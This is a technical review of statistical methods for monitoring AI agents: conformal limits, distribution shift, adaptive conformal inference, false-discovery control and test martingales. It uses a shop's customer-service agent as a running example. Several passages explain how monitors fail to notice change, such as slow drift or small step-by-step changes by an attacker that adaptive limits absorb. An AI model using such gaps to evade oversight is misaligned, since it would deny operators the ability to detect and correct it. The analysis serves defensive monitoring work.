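- In one place, five volatile agents have coverage below 75%. In another, 11 do.
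- Coverage for volatile agents supposedly falls to 68% at the 72-hour horizon, where it is at its worst. That is still higher than their 64.6% average.

Different horizons or test periods might explain some of these differences, but the paper doesn't mention any. The abstract that ICML lists under the title *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* repeats the 80.4% average. The data release lists a script that reproduces one of the companion paper's correlations, but none for the conformal intervals. To find out which figures are right, a reader would have to rebuild the intervals from the table of scores.

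The reported widths also conflict. The average 72-hour interval is 0.195 wide, yet the 72-hour intervals listed for four coding agents are only 0.07 to 0.08 wide. Two of these agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, belong to the volatile group and should have wider intervals than most. If Claude Code's interval were 0.195 wide, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.70 and include the current scores of Cline and OpenHands, the next two agents on the list.

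### Rankings and pipelines

Gao and colleagues use the same method to judge which differences between agents are large enough to support a ranking. They compute an interval for the difference between two agents' scores and leave the pair unranked if the interval contains zero. At α = 0.20, this ranks 847 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 69%.

Gao and colleagues claim that at most 20% of the ranked pairs will be in the wrong order, but the guarantee only limits the share of *all* pairs whose difference falls outside its interval to 20%. Those pairs could all be among the 69% that the method ranks, so up to 29% of the ranked pairs could be wrong. Gao and colleagues also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which directly targets the share of errors among ranked pairs. It ranks fewer pairs (612), as expected from a stricter rule, but its p-values still depend on exchangeable errors.

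Gao and colleagues combine the uncertainties of two agents working in sequence. If the first agent has a standard deviation of 0.031 and the second 0.065, the combined standard deviation is 0.072 if the agents' errors are independent and at most 0.096 otherwise. The researchers checked these formulas on simulated pipelines. The inputs in their example measure disagreement between platforms about Claude Code and a browser agent, so the combined figure doesn't measure how often the second agent would repeat the first one's mistakes.

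### Does the score measure behaviour?

Several events can move the composite a long way without any change in what the agent does:

| Event | Change in composite |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a trivial update after 30 days without one | +0.030 |
| An agent with no benchmark results publishes its first, a score of 80% | +0.105 |
| The agent's GitHub stars double | +0.005 |
| Average sentiment rises by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 | +0.010 |

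These figures follow from the companion paper's formulas. The trivial update would take the score outside a typical 6-hour interval, which extends only 0.022 above the forecast. The first benchmark result would take it outside even the 72-hour interval.

Most of the hourly change in scores probably comes from sentiment, because AgentPulse checks benchmark results only once a day and adoption changes slowly on a logarithmic scale. The one-hour interval may therefore mainly forecast how people will talk about an agent online. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these people are not a representative sample of users. Bluesky alone supplied 43.5% of the posts, and the software that rates their tone handles only English.

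A real decline in behaviour could easily go unnoticed. If a coding agent began deleting users' files, the composite would fall only once enough people complained in public or the agent's benchmark results got worse. Agents that a company runs privately, like the shop's, don't appear in the data.

The composite isn't a good measure of ability either. Its rank correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 0.03 among the 11 agents with published results. Without the adoption part, the correlation was 0.57. Closed products such as OpenAI Codex get an adoption score of zero because their usage isn't public, so missing data lowers their composite score even when their benchmark results are strong.

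Gao and colleagues justify the score mainly with a different test. Across 35 agents, a combination of the benchmark and sentiment parts had a rank correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Running the same script on the released data gives 0.43 and 0.18, and the second figure is compatible with no relationship. According to AgentPulse's documentation, the differences come from the date of the snapshot and from a filter that nobody reapplied to the Stack Overflow data. Even the original figures show only that the two parts are related to popularity. Gao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether uncertainty in these scores reflects uncertainty in behaviour.

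The shop could apply the forecasting method to a score that does measure behaviour, such as the average divergence of the runs completed each hour. At 10,000 runs a month, about 14 runs finish each hour. If one of them was like Run B, with a score of 0.34, and the rest were ordinary, the hourly average would rise by about 0.016. Ordinary variation between runs moves the average by that much. An hourly score can reveal a change that affects many runs, but the shop would still need a limit on individual runs to find a single bad one.

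### Conformal limits in production

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal ones that use tools. None of the studies described so far put a conformal limit on the individual runs of an agent serving real users, though a company could do so without publishing it.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues describe common rules that agent pipelines use to decide whether to answer a question or escalate it, such as taking a majority vote or acting when the model's confidence is high. They point out that these rules come with no guarantee about the error rate for a finite amount of data.

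AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a working design for conformal monitoring of language models in financial services. The model chooses among several answers, and the system keeps every answer whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. If only one answer remains, the system accepts it. Otherwise it sends the case to a person. The average number of answers kept serves as a warning signal, which is useful in finance, where the correct answer may not be known for months.

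The demonstration used multiple-choice exam questions and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. It used 306 questions for calibration and had a coverage target of 90%. In two ordinary batches, the system kept an average of 1.62 and 1.70 answers per question. In a third batch with 40 difficult questions added, it kept 2.28, and the share of cases sent to a person rose from about 40% to 59%. Coverage was between 92% and 94% in all three batches.

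AWS presents the third batch as evidence that the signal detects harder questions without the correct answers. However, AWS selected the difficult questions by the model's low confidence, which makes the system keep more answers, so the increase in answers kept was almost certain. Coverage of 92% in that batch is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it because questions chosen for their difficulty are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. An operator adapting the design to agents would also have to replace the fixed list of answers with a score for a whole run.

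## Theory: what remains guaranteed when behaviour shifts

Every guarantee so far has required new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. This assumption will eventually fail for an agent in daily use, because its customers, model and tools all change. Some weaker guarantees still hold, and the choice between them depends on what has changed.

### What can change

| What changes | Example at the shop | Does the same task still get similar scores? |
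|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Complaints double after a delivery strike | Yes |
| The agent | The provider updates the model, staff rewrite the instructions, or the agent's memory fills up | No |
| Tools and surroundings | The order database keeps timing out, so the agent repeats its look-ups | No |
| The scoring instrument | An updated model judge grades every run five points higher | No, although the agent behaves as before |

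Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and concept drift is a change in the response to a given input. Paoletti's example of concept drift is a system that follows a new policy.

The shop wants alarms for changes in the agent, and probably for failing tools, but not for changes in the customers or the judge. A rise in the average score from 0.12 to 0.18 looks the same whatever caused it, so to find the cause, the shop has to keep the other possible causes fixed. Regrading old runs shows whether the judge has changed. Giving the agent the same test requests every week, in a copy of the shop's systems, removes the effect of the customers.

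### How much coverage a shift can cost

Take the 19 calibration scores from the earlier example, with a limit of 0.31 at α = 0.10. Suppose a model update raises every score by half. The scores of 0.22, 0.26 and 0.31 become 0.33, 0.39 and 0.465, so 15 of the 19 stay within the limit, against 18 before. The share outside it goes from 5% to 21%. (Both figures are slightly flattering, because the same scores set the limit.)

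If the update had halved every score instead, all 19 would lie within the limit and alarms would almost stop.

A simple bound covers all such cases. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of the calibration scores, $P_1$ for that of the new scores and d for the distance between them, and assume that the runs are independent. Once the shop has its calibration set, the limit is a fixed number, so

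$$P_1(S \le \hat{q}) \ge P_0(S \le \hat{q}) - d.$$

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is the ordinary coverage, which is at least 1−α. Coverage after the shift is therefore at least 1−α−d.

The same bound holds without independence if d is the distance between the joint distribution of the whole sequence and that of any exchangeable sequence, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

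The bound is often pessimistic because the limit is a single cut-off, and only the gap between the two distributions at that cut-off matters. In the example, the largest gap at any cut-off is 5 of the 19 scores, or 26 percentage points, but the gap at the limit of 0.31 is 3 of the 19, or 16 points.

In a few cases the shop can calculate an upper bound on d. If complaints rise from 20% to 40% of runs and the agent handles each kind of request as before, d is at most 0.2, so coverage is at least 70%. With the earlier figures of 60% coverage on complaints and 97.5% on everything else, coverage would fall from 90% to 82.5%.

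Usually nobody can know d in advance, because it compares past scores with scores that don't exist yet. Last month's runs don't show how next month's model will behave, so a calibration set of any size is compatible with any value of d. Barber and colleagues note that coverage may end up too high or too low, and that we can't tell which beforehand without further assumptions.

Measuring the shift afterwards takes time. Even if the shop knew the old distribution exactly, it would need roughly 1,000 new runs to estimate the largest gap at any cut-off to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

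### Giving recent runs more weight

If an agent changes gradually, last week's runs are a better guide to today's than last year's. Barber and colleagues therefore give each calibration run a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new run a weight of 1. Each run's share, $\tilde{w}_i$, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new run's. The limit is the smallest score for which the calibration runs scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1−α, or infinity if no score qualifies. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary limit.

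Write S for the whole sequence of scores and $S^{(i)}$ for the same sequence with the new score and calibration score i swapped. Then, for data of any kind,

$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}_w) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S, S^{(i)}).$$

This proof extends the earlier one about ranks. In any weighted list, the scores above the list's 1−α quantile have a combined share of at most α. If no swap changed the distribution of the sequence, the new score would therefore exceed the limit with probability at most α. Each swap that changes the distribution can raise this probability by at most the distance between the original and swapped distributions, multiplied by the share of the run swapped with the new one.

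When runs are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between run i's distribution and the new run's. If all the calibration runs come from one distribution, the simple bound is therefore about twice as tight as the weighted bound. The weighted bound is more useful when some calibration runs are more like the new run than others.

A common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ for every run that has passed since. With ρ = 0.99, a run 100 places back has a weight of 0.37. Barber and colleagues work out two cases for independent runs:

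- If the distribution moves by at most r per run, coverage falls by at most 2r/(1−ρ). For r = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points.
- If the distribution changed abruptly k runs ago and has been stable since, coverage falls by at most $\rho^k$. That allows a loss of 37 points after 100 runs but less than 5 points after 300, which is about a day's work for the shop's agent.

The weights must not depend on the scores. The shop can decide beforehand to favour recent runs, but it can't look at the scores and then give less weight to the ones it dislikes.

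Recency weights also restrict how low the false alarm rate can be set. With ρ = 0.99, the new run's share of the total weight never falls below 1%, so the limit is infinite for any α below 0.01, however many past runs the shop has.

Barber and colleagues tested these weights on simulated data and on Australian electricity records, with ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the forecasting model for each new case:

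| Data | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, recency weights | Width, equal weights | Width, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no shift | 90.0% | 90.7% | 3.31 | 3.39 |
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 5.99 | 6.83 |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 3.73 | 4.29 |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2% | 89.0% | 0.565 | 0.606 |

The weights recovered most of the lost coverage but made the intervals 7–15% wider under shift. Much of the original problem was an outdated forecast. When the forecasting model also gave recent data more weight, coverage under shift was 89–91% and the intervals, at 4.13, 3.45 and 0.527, were narrower than the original ones.

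### Correcting for a new mix of tasks

When only the tasks change, an operator can do better than favouring recent runs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration run by how much more common its kind of input has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ at calibration}}.$$

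If complaints rise from 20% to 40% of runs, each past complaint gets a weight of 2 and all other past runs get 0.75 each. The new run gets the weight for its own type, and the limit is calculated from the shares as before. If the ratio is correct and the agent responds to each kind of input as it used to, coverage is again at least 1−α.

Unequal weights make the limit less stable, because it depends on fewer runs. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

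$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 20 complaints among 99 calibration runs, weights of 2 for complaints and 0.75 for other runs give an effective sample size of 79. If complaints rose to 80% of runs, the weights would be 4 and 0.25, and the effective size would be 31. For recency weights with ρ = 0.99, the effective size never exceeds 199, however long the record.

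Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on NASA measurements of aerofoil noise. They resampled the test data to change the mix of inputs and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more between repetitions. Coverage varied just as much for an unweighted method given only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

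In that test, the researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift. An operator usually has to estimate them. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$ as the weight, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that an input is new. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%. One of the two classifiers sometimes assigned a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. Each input had only five measurements, and estimating weights for the full text of customers' requests would be much harder.

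When there are only a few task types, the shop can set a separate limit for each instead of using weights. One limit for complaints and another for all other runs keep coverage at 90% or more within each type, and therefore for any mix of the two. Neither approach helps with a kind of request that never appeared during calibration, because there are no past runs of that kind to weight more heavily, and its group would have an infinite limit.

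Reweighting also fails if the agent begins to respond differently to the same task. Suppose the mix of requests stays the same and a model update raises every score by half. All the weights equal 1, so the limit stays where it was and coverage falls as much as it would without reweighting. To restore coverage, the shop would have to know how the distribution of scores had changed, which it can learn only from new runs.

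The agent can also change its own future tasks. If it refuses too many refunds this week, it will get more complaints next week. Tibshirani and colleagues' correction assumes that the new mix of tasks doesn't depend on what happened in the calibration runs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Stanton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution of the data, including in such cases. However, the general formula adds up the probability of the data in every possible order, and 100 runs have about $10^{158}$ orders. The paper's practical methods need assumptions that simplify this sum. The methods for systems that choose their own next inputs again assume that the response to a given input stays the same.

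### Allowing for a shift of limited size

An operator who can't say how behaviour will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much it will change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this assumption to extend Lindemann and colleagues' monitor, which predicts whether a run will break a temporal-logic rule. The underlying method comes from *Robust Validation* (2020).

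If the total variation distance is at most ε, their formula reduces to running the ordinary algorithm at α−ε instead of α. This is the simple bound in reverse, since coverage of 1−(α−ε) before the shift leaves at least 1−α after it. At α = 0.10, it gives:

| Assumed maximum shift ε | Level used | Smallest calibration set | Limit with the 19 example scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.31 |
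| 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.46 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 99 | Infinite |
| 0.10 | 0 | None is large enough | Infinite |

The assumed shift must therefore be smaller than α. The update that raised every score by half reduced coverage by 16 percentage points, so its distance was at least 0.16, and no finite limit could have allowed for it at α = 0.10. Zhao and colleagues' formula also works with other measures of distance. Some, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, allow a finite limit for a shift of any assumed size, but a large shift requires a very large calibration set.

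An operator can usually set a tighter limit by bounding the shift in scores directly instead of the shift in whole runs. The distance between scores can't be larger than the distance between the runs they summarise, and it is usually much smaller. The distance between whole runs can be large even when the shift at each moment is small. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples adds random noise to the recorded altitude of a simulated F-16 at each moment, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in use. The total variation distance between the two is only about 0.07 at a single moment, but the differences add up over 105 moments to a distance of about 0.73 between whole trajectories.

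The extra width has opposite effects on the two kinds of monitor. Zhao and colleagues' monitor gives more warnings. The shop's monitor raises fewer alarms because its limit is higher, so it misses more harmful runs.

The shop also needs a value for ε. A robotics team might estimate it by comparing a simulator with a few trials on the real machine, but the shop has no similar way to find out how far next month's model will differ from this month's.

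### Adapting the limit after every run

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which AgentPulse uses after new releases, needs no assumption about the size of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

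Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the score at step t fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a score outside the interval lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, while a score inside raises the level by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval. Nine scores inside balance one outside, so the level is steady when 10% of scores fall outside.

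The first step in proving that average coverage approaches the target is to show that the working level stays between −γ and 1+γ. If the level drops below 0, the interval becomes infinite, so the next score must fall inside it and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next score must fall outside it and the level falls. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so the level can never go more than γ beyond either end of the range from 0 to 1.

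Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T then gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Dividing by Tγ and rearranging,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

Because both levels on the right lie in a limited range, the difference between the average miss rate and α is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

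For γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, this bound is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The first figure is larger than α itself, but only because the bound also covers the possibility of too few misses. For too many misses, the numerator is only $\alpha_1 + \gamma$, or 0.105, so the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the steps by more than 21. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

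The proof does not depend on how the scores arise, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one with sudden jumps or one chosen by an opponent who knows the method. Some descriptions of ACI mistakenly say that the shift must be gradual or bounded. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) correctly recommends the approach for arbitrary shifts, "possibly large and discontinuous", and notes that coverage then holds only on average over the stream.

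The confusion may come from another result in the same paper, where Gibbs and Candès bound the error in coverage at a single step. This bound does depend on how fast the data change. It assumes that the process has settled into a steady pattern and that the calibration data stay fixed. Even with no shift and perfectly estimated quantiles, it allows coverage at a typical step to be about 5 percentage points from the target when γ = 0.005. With a larger γ, the limit follows changes faster but fluctuates more.

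### What the long-run average leaves out

An average over thousands of runs can hide long bursts of misses. If 1,000 runs in a row stay inside the interval, the working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.6. A sudden rise in the scores could then cause about 130 misses in a row, and the miss rate over the whole period would still be below 12%. Misses can also occur mostly on one kind of task, because the update does not depend on the kind of task.

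The method has to allow infinite and empty intervals because its proof relies on them. But an operator could get 90% average coverage without looking at any data, by using an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one otherwise. Reaching the coverage target is therefore no evidence that the intervals are informative.

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove that the same long-run bound holds however an operator weights the past data, so the operator can't use average coverage to tell which weighting is better. In their tests on language model outputs, every online method reached the target. A rule that gave more weight to past prompts similar to the current one had no consistent advantage over ordinary ACI with a well-chosen window of recent data.

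The choice of score still affects coverage over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès applied ACI to the volatility of share prices, with the forecast error divided by the forecast as the score. On four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. When they used the undivided error, coverage strayed much further from 90%, although the long-run bound was the same.

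Every update also needs the observed score. Software can compute tool-use divergence as soon as a run ends, but a score that depends on a human grade or a customer's reply is harder to get promptly. If staff stop a run because of a forecast, they can't compute $\mathrm{err}_t$ at all. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched observations as an open problem.

Later methods mostly deal with how to choose the step size γ. According to Opoku and Banahene, some choose it automatically or shrink it over time, while others adjust the limit itself instead of the working level, or add a forecast of future scores. DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, combines several step sizes. In most of Opoku and Banahene's tests, it matched or beat their own method. All of these methods still need to observe the scores.

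### Keeping coverage hides the change

ACI was designed for forecasting, where a miss is an error and the interval should follow the data. In monitoring, a miss is an alarm, and a method that keeps the miss rate at 10% removes the sudden increase in alarms that may be the only sign the agent has changed.

Suppose the shop applies ACI to its 99 calibration runs, with γ = 0.005, and the agent then fails so badly that every new score is higher than every calibration score. A fixed limit would flag all 10,000 runs that month. With ACI, the first 21 runs raise alarms and lower the working level to 0.0055. That is too low for 99 calibration runs to give a finite limit, so the next nine runs pass whatever they score. Those passes raise the level back to 0.01, the limit returns to the highest calibration score, and the tenth run raises an alarm. This cycle of one alarm and nine passes continues for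 the rest of the month.

The shop would get 1,018 alarms, compared with about 1,000 if nothing had changed. An unchanged agent's alarm count under a fixed limit varies by more than 18 from month to month. By the bound above, no change could produce more than 1,021 alarms. Staff who read the first 21 alarms in a row would probably notice something, but anyone looking at the monthly total would not.

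The alarms caused by a smaller change tail off more gradually if the shop also adds new runs to its calibration set. After an update that raises every score by half, the limit in the 19-run example would move from 0.31 towards 0.465. Run B, which scored 0.34, would no longer raise an alarm. The interval would still accurately describe what the agent now does, but it would not show whether that behaviour is acceptable.

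Recency weights create the same problem for slow changes. A drift of 0.0001 per run lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points at any time, but over 5,000 runs, about two weeks at the shop, it could move the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.5. If an agent gets worse slowly enough, or an attacker changes its behaviour in small steps, the limit could move with the behaviour.

The other corrections still compare new runs with the agent's original behaviour. Reweighting by task type changes how much each kind of request counts but not the past runs used for comparison, so a change in how the agent handles those requests remains visible. A robust limit also stays fixed, but it is designed to tolerate changes up to the assumed size.

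ACI moves the evidence of a change from the alarms to the working level. In the example of complete failure, the level falls from 0.1 to almost zero within 21 runs and stays there. An operator who uses ACI should therefore plot the working level and the limit, and investigate when either changes a lot. The long-run bound gives no false-alarm rate for deciding when to investigate, so that decision needs a separate test for change.

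The shop could also keep two limits. A fixed limit, set on runs that staff have checked, would show how far the agent has moved from its approved behaviour. An adaptive limit would pick out the most unusual of today's runs and keep the number of alarms low enough for staff to read. If staff approve a change, such as a fifth tool, they can collect new calibration runs and replace the fixed limit. The definition of normal then changes when a person decides it should, not when the agent drifts.

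## Theory and replayed data: deciding over time that behaviour has changed

An operator with a fixed limit still has to decide which alarms to investigate, and when a series of alarms means that the agent has changed. Both decisions are hard when the agent is busy, because even normal runs regularly set off alarms.

### How few alarms are true

Suppose the shop grows to 10,000 normal runs a day and sets α at 0.05. About 500 normal runs a day will then raise an alarm, even if the agent never changes. If roughly one run in 1,000 is bad, there are 10 bad runs a day. A monitor that catches 80% of them adds 8 true alarms, which is 1.6% of the 508 total. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 42 hours to read one day's alarms.

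With α = 0.001, there would be about 10 false alarms a day. If the monitor still caught 8 bad runs, 44% of the alarms would be true. In practice it would catch fewer, because a higher limit lets more bad runs through.

### Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch

The shop can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described earlier to limit the expected share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate), instead of choosing α and accepting whatever share results. With a target of 20%, the shop would need at least 5,004 calibration runs to flag ten of the day's 10,010 runs.

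On a day with no bad runs, every alarm is false, so the false share is 100% if there are any alarms. The procedure then limits the chance of raising any alarm to 20%.

The usual proof requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. P-values from one calibration set are not independent, because a calibration set with unusually low scores makes all of them too small. Hennhöfer and colleagues cite a proof by Stephen Bates and colleagues that these p-values have the required positive dependence. Reweighting the calibration runs for a new mix of tasks can break that dependence, since the weights also enter every comparison. The shop would then need a procedure designed for weighted p-values, such as weighted conformalized selection.

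This guarantee, like the coverage guarantee, is an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set could produce too many false alarms every day. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software offers a correction that raises the p-values so that, with a probability such as 90%, they are valid for the shop's own set. In their tests, the correction reduced the worst false-alarm shares, but the software found fewer anomalies.

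Batching also causes a delay, because the shop has to wait until the end of the day to compare the runs. Versions that decide after each run are more cautious because they cannot use later p-values.

### Repeated checks of the miss rate

At α = 0.05, one normal run in 20 falls outside the interval, so a single miss is hardly evidence that the agent has changed. Testing whether the share of misses has moved away from 5% is an alternative, but repeating the test makes a false alarm much more likely.

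Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 5%. Every evening the shop tests all the runs since launch, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 evenings and 37% after 100. If the shop never stopped checking, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

A confidence sequence solves this problem by using a wider margin that holds at all checks simultaneously. Fang uses one to bound the average true miss rate. An interval's true miss rate is its probability of missing, given everything observed beforehand, and whether it actually misses is a random draw with that probability.

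After 10,000 runs with about 5% misses, one of Fang's margins is 1.0 percentage point at 95% confidence, compared with 0.36 for a single one-sided check. Detecting a rise with a margin of this kind would require an observed miss rate of about 6.1%, while a single check would require only 5.4%.

The confidence sequence needs neither exchangeability nor independence, because the difference between an observed miss and its true probability averages zero whatever has happened before. The shop could keep its fixed limit and test whether the average miss rate has risen above, say, 7%. The two extra percentage points would allow for an unlucky calibration set.

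Fang also uses confidence sequences to modify adaptive conformal inference, so that with high probability the average true miss rate never exceeds α. When unknown shifts are possible, no method with finite intervals can guarantee a true miss rate of at most α on every single run, since the agent may change just after the shop fixes an interval. Even guaranteeing the average makes the intervals less precise. At α = 0.05, the first 19 intervals must almost always be infinite, because one certain miss among so few runs would put the average above 5%. If the average covers only a recent window of fixed length, the loss of precision is permanent.

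### Building a test martingale

A count of misses discards information, because a score just above the limit counts the same as one far beyond it. A conformal test martingale instead uses the p-value of every run. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets against exchangeability by a gambler who starts with a stake of 1.

The first step is to rank each run among all the runs so far, including itself:

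$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : S_i > S_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i \le t : S_i = S_t\}}{t},$$

where $u_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, a new score of 0.35 is below only one of them, so its p-value is $(1+u)/20$, between 0.05 and 0.10. The new run then joins the reference data, and the next run is the 21st.

If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If we know the first t scores but not their order, each is equally likely to be the latest, so $p_t$ is uniform. The earlier p-values then depend only on the order of the earlier scores and the tie-breaking numbers. That order doesn't affect $p_t$, so $p_t$ is independent of the earlier p-values.

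The second step is a bet that pays more for smaller p-values. A common choice multiplies the stake by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$:

| p-value | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 50 |

The bet is fair, because the average multiplier for a uniform p-value is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\,dp = 1.$$

The third step is to let the gambler bet the whole stake on every run. After t bets, the stake is

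$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

Under exchangeability, the expected stake after the next bet always equals the current stake. A non-negative sequence with this property and a starting value of 1 is a test martingale, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines it. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

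To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches c. Fair bets cannot raise the expected stake above 1, whatever the stopping rule. The gambler ends with at least c whenever the stake reaches c, so c times the probability of reaching c is at most 1.

An operator who raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check. If the stake starts at 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which takes it past the threshold. A single run would need a p-value of 0.000025 or less to reach the threshold from the same start.

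The gambler may change the bet from run to run, but only based on past p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that any martingale with access to the full data, not just the p-values, stays constant under exchangeability, so it could never accumulate evidence.

*Testing randomness* (2019) applies the method to 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal data, replayed one at a time. The martingale detected that the digits were not in random order, and the growth of the stake showed that it would have been desirable to retrain a digit classifier after about the 2,400th digit.

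The shop can watch several scores, each with its own martingale, so that one aspect of behaviour doesn't mask another. With 12 scores and a threshold of 1,200 for each, the chance of any false alarm is still at most 1%. Five p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise a stake from 1 to that threshold.

### Why one fixed calibration set causes trouble

The p-values are not independent if the shop compares every new run with the same 99 calibration runs, though this would be simpler. If the calibration scores happened to be low, new p-values will tend to be small for as long as the shop uses those scores.

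Suppose an unlucky calibration set gives 15% of normal runs p-values of 0.10 or less. A gambler who had learned this could expect to multiply the stake by 100 in about 380 runs, even though the agent had not changed. Ville's inequality does not apply, because the bets are no longer fair. For this reason, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe their plots of martingales computed from a fixed calibration set as illustrative.

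There are several ways around the problem:

- The shop can rank each run among all earlier ones, as in the formula above.
- It can draw a fresh calibration set for every new run, which takes far more data.
- It can use Hennhöfer and colleagues' correction for a single calibration set. If the correction fails with probability at most δ and the runs are independent, the chance of a false alarm at 100 is at most 1% + δ.

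Ranking each run among all earlier runs lets changed runs into the reference data, which can hide a change. Suppose the shop starts betting at run 100 and the agent fails at that point, so that every new score is higher than every normal one. The stake typically passes 100 on the third failed run. After about 210 failed runs, failures make up so much of the reference data that the stake begins to shrink. A total failure would have raised the alarm long before then, but a milder change might blend into the reference data and never raise it.

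### Stakes lost in quiet periods

Most individual bets lose, but rare large wins keep the average multiplier at 1. With $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, the stake typically falls by about 18% per normal run. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) likewise notes that its martingales always lose capital when the data are exchangeable.

After 100 normal runs, the typical stake is about four billionths. Reaching 100 from there takes 15 p-values of 0.01, instead of the three needed at the start. After 1,000 normal runs, it takes 123. An agent that has behaved well for a long time could therefore fail many times before the alarm goes off.

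Restarting the bets makes the monitor quicker to react, but the effect on the guarantee depends on how the operator does it:

| Method | What the guarantee becomes |
|---|---|
| Start again from 1 each month | At most a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, so up to 12% in a year |
| Divide the original stake among gamblers who start in different weeks | Still at most 1% in total |
| Add a new gambler with a stake of 1 at every run (the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure) | On average, at least c runs until the first false alarm at threshold c |

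For the second method, the shop could give the gambler who starts in week k a share of 1/(k(k+1)), since these shares add up to 1. The gambler for week 10 starts with 1/110 and has to multiply it by 11,000. That takes six p-values of 0.01, only three more than a gambler who starts with the full stake needs.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives a much weaker guarantee against false alarms than Ville's inequality. With a threshold of 20,000 and 10,000 runs a day, that guarantee allows a false alarm about every two days on average.

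### Small changes take many runs to detect

Suppose a change raises the share of p-values at or below 0.05 from 5% to 10% and leaves the rest evenly spread. Even a gambler who knew this in advance would need about 220 runs to turn a stake of 1 into 100. If the share rose only to 6%, the gambler would need about 4,600 runs.

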